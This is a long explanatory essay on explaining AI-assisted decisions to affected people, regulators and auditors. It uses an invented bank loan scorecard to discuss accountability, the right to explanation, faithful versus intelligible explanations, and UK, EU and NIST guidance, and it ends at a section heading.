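# Explaining AI Outputs to Stakeholders: What Accountability for High-Impact Decisions Requires

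## The people and systems involved in an AI-based decision

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a treatment or a benefit. Such a system takes in data about a person and produces an output: a score, a ranking, a label or a text. The decision is the action the organisation then takes towards the person based on that output, whether or not an employee takes part. The organisation is the decision-maker and answers for the decision, even if it bought the system from someone else. The affected person is the person the decision is about.

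An AI system's output is different from the decision based on it, though people easily confuse the two. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes them in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What is ADM?* (2026). In one example, a hospital's system predicts how urgent each incoming patient's case is, and the hospital uses that prediction to triage patients. In another, an insurer turns drivers' social media posts into a risk score and uses it to set their premiums. The prediction and the score are outputs on which the hospital and the insurer base their decisions. A patient who asks why the wait was so long needs an explanation of both the prediction and the hospital's rule for acting on it.

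### A loan application

The following example is invented. A bank decides on small personal loans by adding up points:

Points = 40 + 20 × monthly income (in thousands of euros) − 30 × monthly debt repayments (in thousands of euros) − 10 × missed payments + 0.5 × months at current address

The pass mark is 60. An applicant earns €2,400 a month, repays €600 a month on existing debts, has missed 2 payments and has lived at the current address for 6 months. The applicant's score is 40 + 48 − 18 − 20 + 3 = 53, which is seven points short, so the bank refuses the loan.

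Each item of input data, such as income, is called a feature. Lenders use the term "scorecard" for a model like this one, which adds up points for each feature. For example, SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, now scores consumers from 100 to 999 by adding up points for twelve criteria, including payment defaults and how long they have lived at their current address. Its earlier method used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*

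### From the application form to the letter

People make most of the choices in a credit scorecard before anyone applies. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, describe the usual sequence. Developers first define a bad outcome, typically a payment more than 90 days late within a fixed period. They clean the records of past borrowers and remove some variables, sometimes for regulatory reasons unrelated to predictive power. They divide each remaining variable into bands. For each band, they divide the share of all reliable borrowers who fall into it by the share of all defaulters who do. The logarithm of that ratio is the band's "weight of evidence". The developers then use a statistical method called logistic regression to fit a coefficient to each variable, and convert the result into points. On Poretschkin and Naeven's scale, every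 additional 20 points doubles the odds that a borrower will not default.

An algorithm chose the bands and variables for one scorecard, and people chose them by hand for a second. Both scorecards were built from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers and left out age and number of dependants on ethical grounds. They performed almost equally well on borrowers held back for testing, each with about an 85% chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random reliable borrower.

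Oddly, borrowers in the data with no recorded income defaulted less often (5.5%) than borrowers with middling incomes (6.4% in one band). On the sample card at the start of the paper, a missing income earns 2 points, while an income between 5,000 and 7,000 earns none. Someone at the bank has to decide whether a blank answer should help an applicant, because statistics alone cannot settle that.

It is unclear whether European law counts a scorecard as AI. The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses, but it defines an AI system by its capability to "infer", and Poretschkin and Naeven find the European Commission's guidelines confusing on whether logistic regression has that capability in the required sense. On one reading, the hand-built card falls outside the definition because the data only set its coefficients, while the other card falls inside because an algorithm built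 its bands from the data. Nobody could tell by looking at the invented formula above which way it was made, and the refused applicant would have the same questions in either case.

Once the scorecard is in use, an application passes through six steps.

1. The applicant fills in a form, and the bank adds what a credit bureau holds, such as the two missed payments. People supply this data and can get it wrong.
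2. Software turns the data into features, so that €2,400 becomes 2.4. Developers fixed the rules earlier, including what counts as a missed payment.
3. The model computes the output, 53. Nobody intervenes.
4. Software compares 53 with the pass mark. Managers chose the figure of 60 beforehand, weighing lost business against bad loans.
5. An employee may review the case and may have the power to approve it anyway.
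6. The bank sends a letter. Its staff, or whoever wrote the template, choose how much of all this the applicant learns.

The fifth step varies most. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. According to the banks' own reports, summarised in the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), AI mostly supports human decisions, though banks sometimes automate decisions on small retail loans. Banks also understood "human in the loop" differently. For some it meant only that an employee explained the credit decision to a customer on request. In the accompanying newsletter article, *AI's impact on banking*, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) warn against generalising from so few banks. They add that the banks mainly used models built from decision trees for credit scoring. Such models can combine hundreds of branching rules,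 so the invented scorecard is an easy case.

An employee who only explains refusals afterwards has no part in making them, according to a second piece of ICO draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO counts human involvement as meaningful only if someone with the training to understand the system and the authority to change the result looks at the case before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count. Occasional spot checks are not enough either, because the unchecked cases go through with no human judgement. In the ICO's example of a decision made by a person, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the records and then decides whether to issue a warning.

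### Who asks for an explanation

Several parties may want to know why the bank refused the loan, and they want to know different things.

| Party | Question about the refused loan |
|---|---|
| Affected person | Why did the bank refuse me, did it have its facts right, and what would have changed its mind? |
| Front-line reviewer | Should I rely on this score, overrule it or pass the case up, and what do I tell the customer? |
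| Developer | Does the model work as intended, and if not, which part is at fault? |
| Auditor | Can I reconstruct from the bank's records how it reached 53 and then a refusal? |
| Regulator | Does the bank treat its applicants lawfully, taken across all its loans? |
| Court | Was this refusal lawful, on the evidence that both sides have brought? |

Other lists group these people differently. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), where XAI means explainable AI, puts regulators, judges and auditors into one audience because they all usually evaluate a system or an output after the fact. Their powers and access differ, however. An auditor may have to work without the vendor's help, so *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) frames the question for auditors and regulators as whether they can reconstruct what the system did without privileged access. Developers, specifically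 data scientists, were the original audience for explanation methods. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes their uses as debugging, choosing features and improving training data.

An affected person's "why" can mean several things. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes a bank of more than 50 questions that researchers drew from interviews with 20 designers working on 16 applications. One category covers why the system did not produce a different result, and another covers how a person could get that result. The refused applicant may ask both, and "your missed payments lowered your score by 20 points" answers only the first. Some people will ask the more basic question of whether an institution exercises its power rightfully, by recognised rules and with a way to challenge the result. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that the public wants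 to know this, and that accurate outputs do not settle it.

*From Tool to Agent* (2026) uses the term "explainers-of-record" for front-line employees who had to communicate an AI system's decisions to customers. They answered for decisions they had not made. Sometimes they could neither fully understand a decision nor do much to fix it, even when the system seemed to have missed relevant circumstances. They needed an explanation they could pass on, which differs from what a reviewer needs to judge whether a score is sound.

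People also don't stay in one role. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which people took the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles other than their own. For instance, a bank's complaints officer works for the decision-maker but has to examine its refusals much as an outsider would.

### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

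Writers on the subject use its main terms inconsistently. In September 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification intended to make usage more consistent. ISO/IEC (2025) define explainability as the property of an AI system that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. Under this definition, a system can be explainable to its developers but not to its customers. A system is transparent if the relevant parties receive appropriate information about it, such as its data sources, design choices and limitations.

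A model has intrinsic interpretability if people can understand its criteria and how it decides from its own structure. Somebody with access to a file of millions of parameters can inspect every number and still learn nothing about why the model refused an applicant. The invented scorecard is fully interpretable, since anyone who can multiply can work out the 53 by hand. But if the bank keeps the formula secret, the scorecard's interpretability doesn't help the applicant understand the decision. A bank could also publish every detail of a large neural network and be transparent about a model that nobody can understand.

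*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines these terms differently. In NIST's usage, transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why, including what the output means to the user. Interpretability for NIST therefore concerns the meaning of an output, whereas intrinsic interpretability for ISO/IEC concerns the form of a model. The ISO/IEC usage is more useful when the same output has to satisfy several audiences, because it separates what is true of the model from what a particular reader can understand. Its drawback is that ISO/IEC also call the system's output a "decision", which hides the step from 53 points to a refusal.

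Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model determines its outputs in general, and a local explanation describes how it determined one of them. For the bank's scorecard, the formula is the global explanation. The local explanation is the applicant's sum, calculated from the formula, which shows 18 points lost to debt repayments and 20 to missed payments. When nobody can read a model directly, analysts need a separate method to produce either kind of explanation after training. The result is a post hoc explanation, such as one that gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output.

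A complete explanation of a score may not explain the decision based on it. SCHUFA publishes its points so that consumers can add them up, but a bank combines the SCHUFA score with other data and applies its own rule to the result, so a consumer can check every point and still not know why the bank rejected their application.

### Accountability

In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. The virtue is a positive quality that people look for in officials and organisations, while the mechanism is an arrangement under which someone can hold an actor to account. The second sense is more useful here because an observer can check whether the arrangement exists. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must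 explain and defend its conduct to the forum, which may question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Bovens divides account-giving into three stages. The actor first informs the forum about its conduct and, particularly after a failure, explains and justifies it. The forum then questions the actor and may doubt the information or the legitimacy of the conduct. Finally, the forum judges the conduct. Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever imposes, because without it the actor merely provides information without commitment. Some scholars disagree and consider reporting and debate sufficient. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because forums can also reward, and because ombudsmen in many countries often secure redress even though they cannot formally punish anyone. The consequences can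 come from outside the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

In the loan example, the bank is the actor. The scorecard cannot be an actor because it has no conduct to justify and nothing to lose, and the employee at the counter gives an account on the bank's behalf. A letter showing the applicant's full score calculation would belong to the first stage but cover only part of it, because the calculation explains the output without justifying the pass mark or the practice of giving people fewer points for having recently moved house. The applicant can raise those objections only if the bank has to respond.

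It is less clear whether the applicant is a forum. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) treats regulators as the forum and adds the public as a third party, with courts often arbitrating disputes over harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) goes further, holding that a person harmed by an actor's blameworthy action almost always belongs to the forum and may demand an explanation. On Bovens's definition, much depends on what consequences the applicant can trigger. A refused customer acting alone can do little to a bank beyond going elsewhere, but if the customer can turn to an ombudsman, a regulator or a court, their questions may lead to consequences for the bank.

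Bovens points out that transparency alone does not meet the definition of accountability, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular forum will scrutinise it. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, those who apply his account to algorithms say that explainability is also necessary for accountability but not sufficient. Accountability also requires records. *Accountability Capture* (2025) observes that on Bovens's model any record-keeping can support accountability if it helps an actor give its account to a forum. For the refused loan, the bank would have to keep the data as it stood on the day, the version of the formula, the pass mark and a note of what any reviewer did. If the bank later lowers the pass mark to 50 and keeps no record of the old one, an auditor who recalculates the applicant's score of 53 will wrongly conclude that the applicant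 had passed.

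## What explanations are for

An auditor who recalculates the refused applicant's 53 points wants to know whether the bank followed its own rules. The applicant probably wants a loan, either by getting this refusal reversed or by doing better on the next application. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) sort the purposes of explaining an algorithm's decisions into justification, recourse and contestation. Information that suits one of these purposes can be useless for another.

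### Justification, recourse and contestation

Justification concerns whether an organisation should use a system at all, and it applies to everyone the system makes decisions about. The evidence comes from many cases and covers how accurately the model predicts, whether it works as well for one group as for another, and whether it measures the right thing. A model that accurately predicts patients' health costs, for example, may still be a poor guide to how ill they are. Ordinary applicants can't check any of this, so Huang and Grote put the burden of proof on developers and decision-makers.

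Recourse is the ability to get a better decision in future by changing something about one's situation. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview can look for an internship. If the applicant learns instead that being three years younger would have led to an interview, the explanation offers no recourse. Advice on how to get a better decision next time assumes that the earlier decision was sound.

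Contestation means challenging a past decision as wrong in order to have it reversed. The affected person and the decision-maker are adversaries here, because the person suspects an error that the decision-maker may not want found. Under Huang and Grote's definition, the person needs information showing a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but does not have to prove the decision wrong before that review.

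Other writers classify these purposes differently. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts correcting a mistaken record as recourse, whereas the definitions above count it as contestation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three aims from the affected person's perspective: understanding a decision, contesting it, and learning what to change. The list does not include whether the organisation should use the system in the first place.

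In the loan example, the bank could truthfully tell the applicant that €350 more in monthly income would have added the missing seven points. That helps with recourse. But suppose one of the two missed payments on the credit bureau's file was really another customer's. With a correct file, the applicant would have scored 63 and received the loan, but they couldn't learn this from the explanation about income. They might spend a year looking for better-paid work when correcting the file would have been enough. The applicant could quickly spot the mistake in a plain list of the data the bank used. If the data is accurate, though, the list offers little recourse, because the applicant can't change past payments.

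Neither the sentence about income nor the list shows whether the bank should give people fewer points for having recently moved. To justify that, the bank would need figures showing that recent movers default more often, and a reason to think it fair to count a move against them. Even excellent figures would not help this applicant, because a scorecard can be accurate for nearly everybody while the bank has the wrong number of missed payments on file for one person.

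Recourse and contestation usually involve different features. Huang and Grote point out that recourse needs features a person can change, while complaints of discrimination tend to concern features such as race or age. They also doubt that counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the input would have changed the decision, reveal most kinds of error.

Recourse can also make people more dependent on the organisation that refused them. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, imagines a child protection agency that uses an algorithm to tell parents how to get back a child the state has removed, perhaps by quitting alcohol or moving house. The parents gain a way to reach a goal that matters enormously to them, but they have to reorganise their lives on the advice of a system they can't question. The loan applicant is in a milder version of the same position. Earning €350 more, repaying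 about €235 less each month or staying 14 months longer at the same address would each have been enough to get the loan, and the bank chooses which of these to mention. Pamuk concludes that governments should instead justify their systems as a whole to the public, by standards that citizens settle politically.

### Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation

The three purposes give people reasons to want explanations, but showing that a bank owes them one requires a further argument. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh offers an influential argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She borrows T. M. Scanlon's account of rights, in which a right protects an important interest by limiting what decision-makers may do. Her argument has four premises.

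1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy" when they deal with powerful institutions they cannot avoid.
2. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Explanations come at a cost that nobody affected could reasonably reject.
5. Decision-makers in such institutions therefore have a duty to explain.

She uses "informed self-advocacy" for a group of abilities people should have: to present their interests to those who make the rules, to plan their own conduct around the rules, and to get mistakes and unfairness corrected. Planning corresponds roughly to recourse, and correcting mistakes to contestation. The interest in self-advocacy is strong enough to justify a right only in institutions that are both hierarchical and "non-voluntary". Non-voluntary institutions exercise power people can't avoid or distribute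 goods they can hardly do without. A bank might qualify where people need credit to pay for an education.

Vredenburgh illustrates the threat with IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. The city used its results in deciding whom to fire, and the fired teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. She thinks the problem can arise without computers, as in Kafka's *The Trial*, where human officials never tell Josef K. what he is accused of.

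The duty she defends covers two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, or for applying it as the decision-maker did. A causal explanation describes what generally causes the result the rule is meant to reward, such as repaying a loan. Neither has to describe the computation behind a particular output. The invented scorecard shows why causal explanations matter. Advice based only on its formula could help applicants pass without making them any better at repaying debts, because they can gain seven points by staying put for 14 months.

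### Whether people need explanations or something else

An obvious objection to the third premise is that people who want to correct unfair decisions may need only evidence that something went wrong. Vredenburgh tests this on the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected every time. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

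So a piece of evidence was enough for Behm, and no employer ever gave him an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most people in his position don't have a lawyer for a father and would not have seen what the score meant. An employer that rejects someone over a poor credit score may be using it as a stand-in for trustworthiness, and applicants can dispute that only if they know it is the employer's reason. This is a good reply, but the case supports free legal advice at least as strongly as it supports explanations.

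Several later writers agree that people need the reasoning behind a decision to contest it. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, hold that transparency about the system is not enough without that reasoning. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that understanding why a decision is correct is more useful for contesting it and for planning than seeing an algorithm's inner workings. However, reasons alone may not reveal a factual error. The refused applicant could read a persuasive account of why missed payments predict default and still not discover that one of the missed payments was somebody else's. The bank would also have to state the facts it applied its rule to.

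In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject the third premise for most cases. They consider several versions of the right, including rights to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. It is hard to know how rare they are, because people who never learn why they were refused seldom know that they had a complaint.

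Vredenburgh says explanations need other protections alongside them. An explanation of why the state denied someone benefits can't help them overturn the denial if there is no appeals process, and an appeals process is of little use to people who can't tell whether to appeal. She also accepts that creating more routes to a scarce good is sometimes better than advising everyone on how to compete for it.

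### Whether algorithms have reasons to give

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2024) doubts that organisations can supply the explanations that would justify a right to explanation. Many philosophers think we explain an event, at least in part, by naming something that made a difference to it. A bank might say that a short loan history made the difference in its decision to refuse a mortgage. The applicant can still ask why loan history matters. The bank may favour a long history because it shows that someone handles credit responsibly, or only because it correlates with affluence, and the second reason is arguably less fair. To judge whether the refusal was fair, the applicant needs to know which factor made the difference and why the bank uses it.

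Taylor sees difficulties with both. In a complex model, it may be impossible to identify reliably what made the difference, and an automated system isn't the kind of thing that has reasons. Taylor therefore recommends judging systems by their outcomes, for example by whether they consistently favour the rich, but admits it is unclear how well this would protect individual autonomy. A refused applicant might learn from outcome data that the bank treats groups equally and still not know what to do next.

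The objection about reasons has less force against Vredenburgh than it first appears, because she places the duty on the organisation. Managers decided to count missed payments, and they can say why. Taylor allows that a system may have reasons by proxy in this way, but observes that companies and institutions often keep those reasons secret too. That secrecy is a poor argument against a duty to disclose, because the duty is meant to end it.

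Patterns that nobody chose, such as the points for a blank income field on Poretschkin and Naeven's sample scorecard, are a harder case. A bank using that card could state the rule and say that it came from past borrowers' records. If nobody at the bank had considered whether the rule was sensible, the bank would have no further reason to give. The duty to explain might at least make somebody consider it.

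When a model is too complex to state as rules, Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model with explicit rules and checking whether its outputs match the original's on new cases. She concedes that the rules will sometimes be abstract and somewhat inaccurate, and that a misleading simplification could give people an illusion of understanding. The inaccuracy she would tolerate depends on the stakes. When a high-stakes decision harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, she would rule out opaque procedures that leave them no chance to understand how to comply. When it distributes benefits, she would accept more abstract explanations, as long as competitors are equally well placed to use them.

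A general description of a rule can be enough to expose a mistake. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian government algorithm that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. A seasonal worker who earned nothing for months would appear to have had an income throughout, and so to owe money. Once public campaigns had publicized the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without a detailed explanation of their own case. The general description was enough because the fault lay in the rule itself, but it would not have exposed a wrong entry in one person's file.

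### What laypeople can understand

The fourth premise concerns cost, and Vredenburgh herself raises the main difficulty with it. A detailed explanation may be accurate but too complicated for most people to use, while a simple one may leave out what they need. Tailoring each explanation to its reader would solve this, but at great expense to the decision-maker. Grote and Paulo (2025) go further, arguing, in Huang and Grote's summary, that laypeople cannot be presumed to have either the statistical literacy or the knowledge of the field needed to interpret algorithmic explanations correctly.

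*Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) provides some experimental support for this worry. Developers wrote explanations of a medical AI system, guided by a policy that required the explanations to be clear and accessible. None complied fully. Of the explanations meant for individual patients, 22% relied on medical terms such as "neovascularization" without context. Others used statistical jargon such as "confusion matrix". However, the experiment is better evidence about how developers write than about what patients can understand, and someone who knows how to write for patients might have done much better with the same material.

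Vredenburgh proposes giving people free access to experts. She cites an Indiana pilot programme that automated decisions on welfare eligibility. A state senator complained that people denied benefits for "failure to cooperate" could no longer call a caseworker to find out which paper or signature was missing. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could, such as a test that repeatedly screens out people with the same diagnosis. Huang and Grote also propose caseworkers, who would help people decide what to ask about a model.

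This answer largely accepts Grote and Paulo's claim about laypeople but disputes what follows from it. Grote and Paulo want independent institutions to establish that models are safe, much as they do for medicines. Grote, writing with Huang a year later, objects that this approach leaves out the individual's agency. But the two also admit that caseworkers would be expensive, and they leave open how much cost is tolerable.

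Even with help available, many people may never ask for an explanation. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) notes that very few ordinary people have used their right to request the data an organisation holds about them, and predicts that even fewer would request an explanation. A right that depends on individual requests leaves the work to the people with the least time and knowledge, and the answer will often come too late to help them.

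### The double-standard objection

Taylor argues that a serious right to explanation would also burden institutions, subjecting banks, hospitals and the police to far more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to actuaries or bank managers. Huang and Grote connect this worry with Zerilli and colleagues (2019), who asked whether people hold algorithms to a stricter standard of transparency than they hold humans. A loan officer may not know how far an applicant's accent influenced a refusal, and the reasons the officer gives afterwards may be wrong. If we accept that, it seems odd to demand more of a scorecard that predicts better. Karlan and Kugelberg likewise see no justification for requiring more of certain automated decisions than of others in similar areas of science policy. Taylor also cites Alex London's observation that many clinical recommendations rest on strong evidence without being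 well explained.

Vredenburgh avoids the charge of inconsistency by applying the right to humans as well. She notes that human decision-makers already owe reasons in many settings. UK employers must give reasons for a dismissal on request, and US agencies must publish the reasons for rules they propose. Mashaw (2007) describes a right to obtain reasons from public bodies as familiar in both European and American administrative law. Vredenburgh also thinks explanations of algorithms are easier to produce, so the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for humans. That inference is doubtful for complex models, because an explanation that is easy to produce may be inaccurate.

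Some writers, including Günther and Kasirzadeh (cited by Taylor), argue that machines should meet a stricter standard than people. Pamuk gives reasons to worry more about an algorithm's advice than about the same advice from an official. People can argue with an official in person. The conditions an algorithm sets are less likely to make intuitive sense to the people who have to meet them. And when people follow its advice, they make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

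Scale also matters, because a flaw in a widely used scorecard affects people at every bank that uses it, whereas one officer's prejudice affects only the applicants that officer meets. Relatedly, Vredenburgh says that personalised explanations would matter less if the government required banks to use several different scoring models.

Whether demanding an explanation holds AI to a higher standard than people depends largely on the kind of explanation. Asking for every step of a computation sets a standard that no one could apply to a loan officer's brain. The double-standard objection is weak against asking the bank for its rule, the facts it relied on and its reasons for the rule, because a competent loan officer should be able to provide all of these.

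### Explanation as respect

All these arguments treat an explanation as a means to something else. Suppose the refused applicant's file is accurate, their circumstances are unlikely to change, and they will never ask for another loan. An explanation would then have little practical use, but some people think the bank would still owe the applicant one. Sarid and Ben-Zvi make this kind of case about public bodies in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*. They regard giving adequate reasons as a significant part of respecting people's agency, and they argue that public bodies compromise that agency when they rely on predictions no human can explain.

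In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) start from a duty of consideration that decision-makers owe to the people they decide about. Using an automated system can violate that duty, so decision-makers have a weighty reason not to use opaque ones. For instance, a bank employee who can't tell what an applicant's score takes into account may be unable to tell whether the bank has properly considered the applicant's circumstances. That would be a failing even if the applicant never asked a question.

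Huang and Grote list this paper and Dishaw's *The Right to Justification* (2025) among those that argue that informed self-advocacy is not enough by itself to ground a right to explanation. Dishaw also holds that justifying an algorithmic decision means giving the reasons for that particular decision. Vredenburgh requires less, since she thinks general rules are often enough.

Basing the duty to explain on respect has the advantage that the duty holds however few people use their explanations. But respect gives less guidance on how much to explain. A bank can check whether a letter contains enough for the applicant to find a wrong entry, but it has no comparable way to check whether the letter is respectful enough. Respect does rule out invented reasons. If the bank gives an explanation that had nothing to do with the refusal, the applicant may be satisfied, but the bank has only managed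 the applicant's reaction. To give a respectful explanation, the bank has to know why it actually refused the application.

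## Knowing the factors and communicating them

A bank may know exactly why it refused a loan application but fail to explain the reason in words the applicant can use. It may also send a clear letter that gives the wrong reason. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the system produced the output, and intelligible if its intended reader can understand and use it. The bank's letter could be both faithful and intelligible, only one of the two, or neither.

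| | Intelligible to the applicant | Not intelligible to the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "You scored 53 points and needed 60. The two missed payments on your credit file took off 20 points, and your debt repayments of €600 a month took off 18." | "S = β₀ + Σβᵢxᵢ = 40 + 48 − 18 − 20 + 3 = 53 < τ. Status: D." |
| Not faithful | "You have not been with your current employer long enough." | "Your sectoral employment profile exceeded our risk appetite under multivariate assessment." |

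The scorecard has no feature for employment, so both letters in the bottom row are false. The clear letter is more harmful, because the applicant may believe it and stay in a bad job for another year to qualify. The letter with the formula gives the whole calculation, but most applicants would have to ring the bank to find out what it means.

An applicant can tell whether a bank's letter makes sense but usually can't tell whether it is true, so customer satisfaction is no evidence that the letters are faithful. The bank's developers can check a letter against the formula, but they are poor judges of whether other people will understand it.

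A bank can give a customer a false explanation without anyone lying. The bank may have replaced its scorecard but kept the old letter template, or an employee may guess at a reason to get a customer off the phone. With a complex model, the post hoc method used to identify the main factors may get them wrong. A letter can also describe the score correctly but the decision incorrectly. If an employee could have approved the application despite the score but refused because of a note on the file, a letter that lists only the scorecard points would omit the employee's reason.

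### NIST's four principles

In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction. They propose four principles for AI systems that have to be explainable and accept that some systems don't have to be.

1. Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or its process.
2. Meaningful: the intended recipients understand the explanation.
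3. Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system generated the output, or how the system works.
4. Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

All four letters satisfy the first principle, which sets no standard of quality. The columns of the table differ on the second principle, whether customers can understand the letter, and the rows differ on the third, whether the letter reflects how the system reached its output. A bank that confirms that customers understand its letters has tested only the second principle. Phillips and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy the first two principles with an explanation that fails the third.

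They also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. Suppose again that one of the applicant's two missed payments was really another customer's. The refusal is then a mistake, but the first letter still explains it accurately, because the scorecard did deduct 20 points for two missed payments. The applicant can discover the mistake because the letter accurately reports the faulty calculation.

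The report illustrates knowledge limits with a system that identifies birds. If the picture shows an apple, the system should report that it found no bird. If the picture shows a blurred bird, it should report that the image is too poor to identify the species. The invented scorecard has no such safeguard. Someone who moved to the country last month has no missed payments on file, so the formula treats them the same as someone who has paid every bill for twenty years. The bank could explain that person's score accurately and clearly in a letter without mentioning that it knew almost nothing about them.

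Phillips and colleagues allow the level of detail to vary with the audience. A neuroscience professor explains a finding differently to a colleague than to an undergraduate, and the simpler version can omit a lot without being wrong. This is sensible, but it makes the accuracy principle hard to enforce, because a bank could defend almost any omission as a simplification. A stricter definition, which their report quotes from Weller, requires a faithful explanation to convey a true understanding "without hiding important details", but someone still has to decide which details are important.

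### Six types of explanation in UK guidance

The UK's guidance on explaining AI decisions covers much more than the reasons for an output. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute (2020), the UK's national institute for data science and AI, distinguish six types of explanation. The right-hand column applies each type to the refused loan.

| Type | What the bank could tell the applicant |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Which factors lowered the score, and by how much |
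| Responsibility | Who built the scorecard, who set the pass mark, and whom to ask for a review |
| Data | Which entries the bank took from the form and which from the credit bureau |
| Fairness | How the bank checks that it treats comparable applicants alike |
| Safety and performance | How often the scorecard's predictions turn out right, and how the bank monitors it |
| Impact | What a refusal may mean for the applicant, and how the bank considered such effects |

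The guidance also separates process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation designed and runs a system, from outcome-based ones, which cover a particular result. Only the rationale depends heavily on how readable the model is. A bank whose model nobody can follow could still state exactly which data it used, who is responsible and where to complain, so the model's complexity doesn't excuse silence on those points.

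This guidance has never been binding. The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes it as good practice, not a statutory code. After the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, the web page for *Explaining decisions made with AI*, by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, carried a notice that the guidance was under review and might change. By mid-2026, the notice on Part 1 stated instead that all the Act's data protection provisions were in force. Part 1 still listed explanation types among its contents.

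The law firm Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026) dates the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making to 31 March 2026. The draft is newer than the joint guidance but covers only decisions made entirely by automated means. The joint guidance also covers decisions that AI assists, so a bank whose employees genuinely review each score would still consult it.

### How people explain things to each other

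Much of the research on intelligible explanations draws on a review by the computer scientist Tim Miller, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Miller surveyed more than 250 publications, mainly from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, to find out how people explain things to one another. He argued that AI researchers had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

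One of his main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, even if they don't say what the alternative is. The refused applicant might be comparing themselves with a colleague who has the same income, debts and time at their current address, but no missed payments. The colleague would score 73, and missed payments account for the whole difference. Or the applicant might be thinking of an otherwise identical application made before they took on more debt, when their repayments were €200 a month. That application would have scored 65 and passed, and debt accounts for the whole difference. Both explanations are faithful, but each answers only one of the applicant's possible questions.

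Miller also found that people seldom give or expect all the causes of an event. Instead, they pick one or two, often the unusual ones. Explanation is also social, like a conversation in which the speaker considers what the listener already knows. People also find causes more satisfying than statistics. An applicant who learns that 9% of similar borrowers default still wants to know what makes those borrowers similar.

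Selecting only some factors makes an explanation shorter and easier to use, but less complete. The faithful, intelligible letter in the table lists two deductions and leaves out the points for income and address. If the bank mentioned only the missed payments, the letter would still be accurate, but the applicant would not learn that lower debt repayments could also have secured the loan.

Sometimes brevity matters more than completeness. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a tornado warning, which tells people to act without explaining why forecasters issued it. A refused borrower has more time to read, so the bank could send the main reasons in the letter and the full calculation on request. Applicants could then check the bank's choice of reasons. However, readers draw their own conclusions about whatever an explanation omits.

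### What laypeople understand from an explanation

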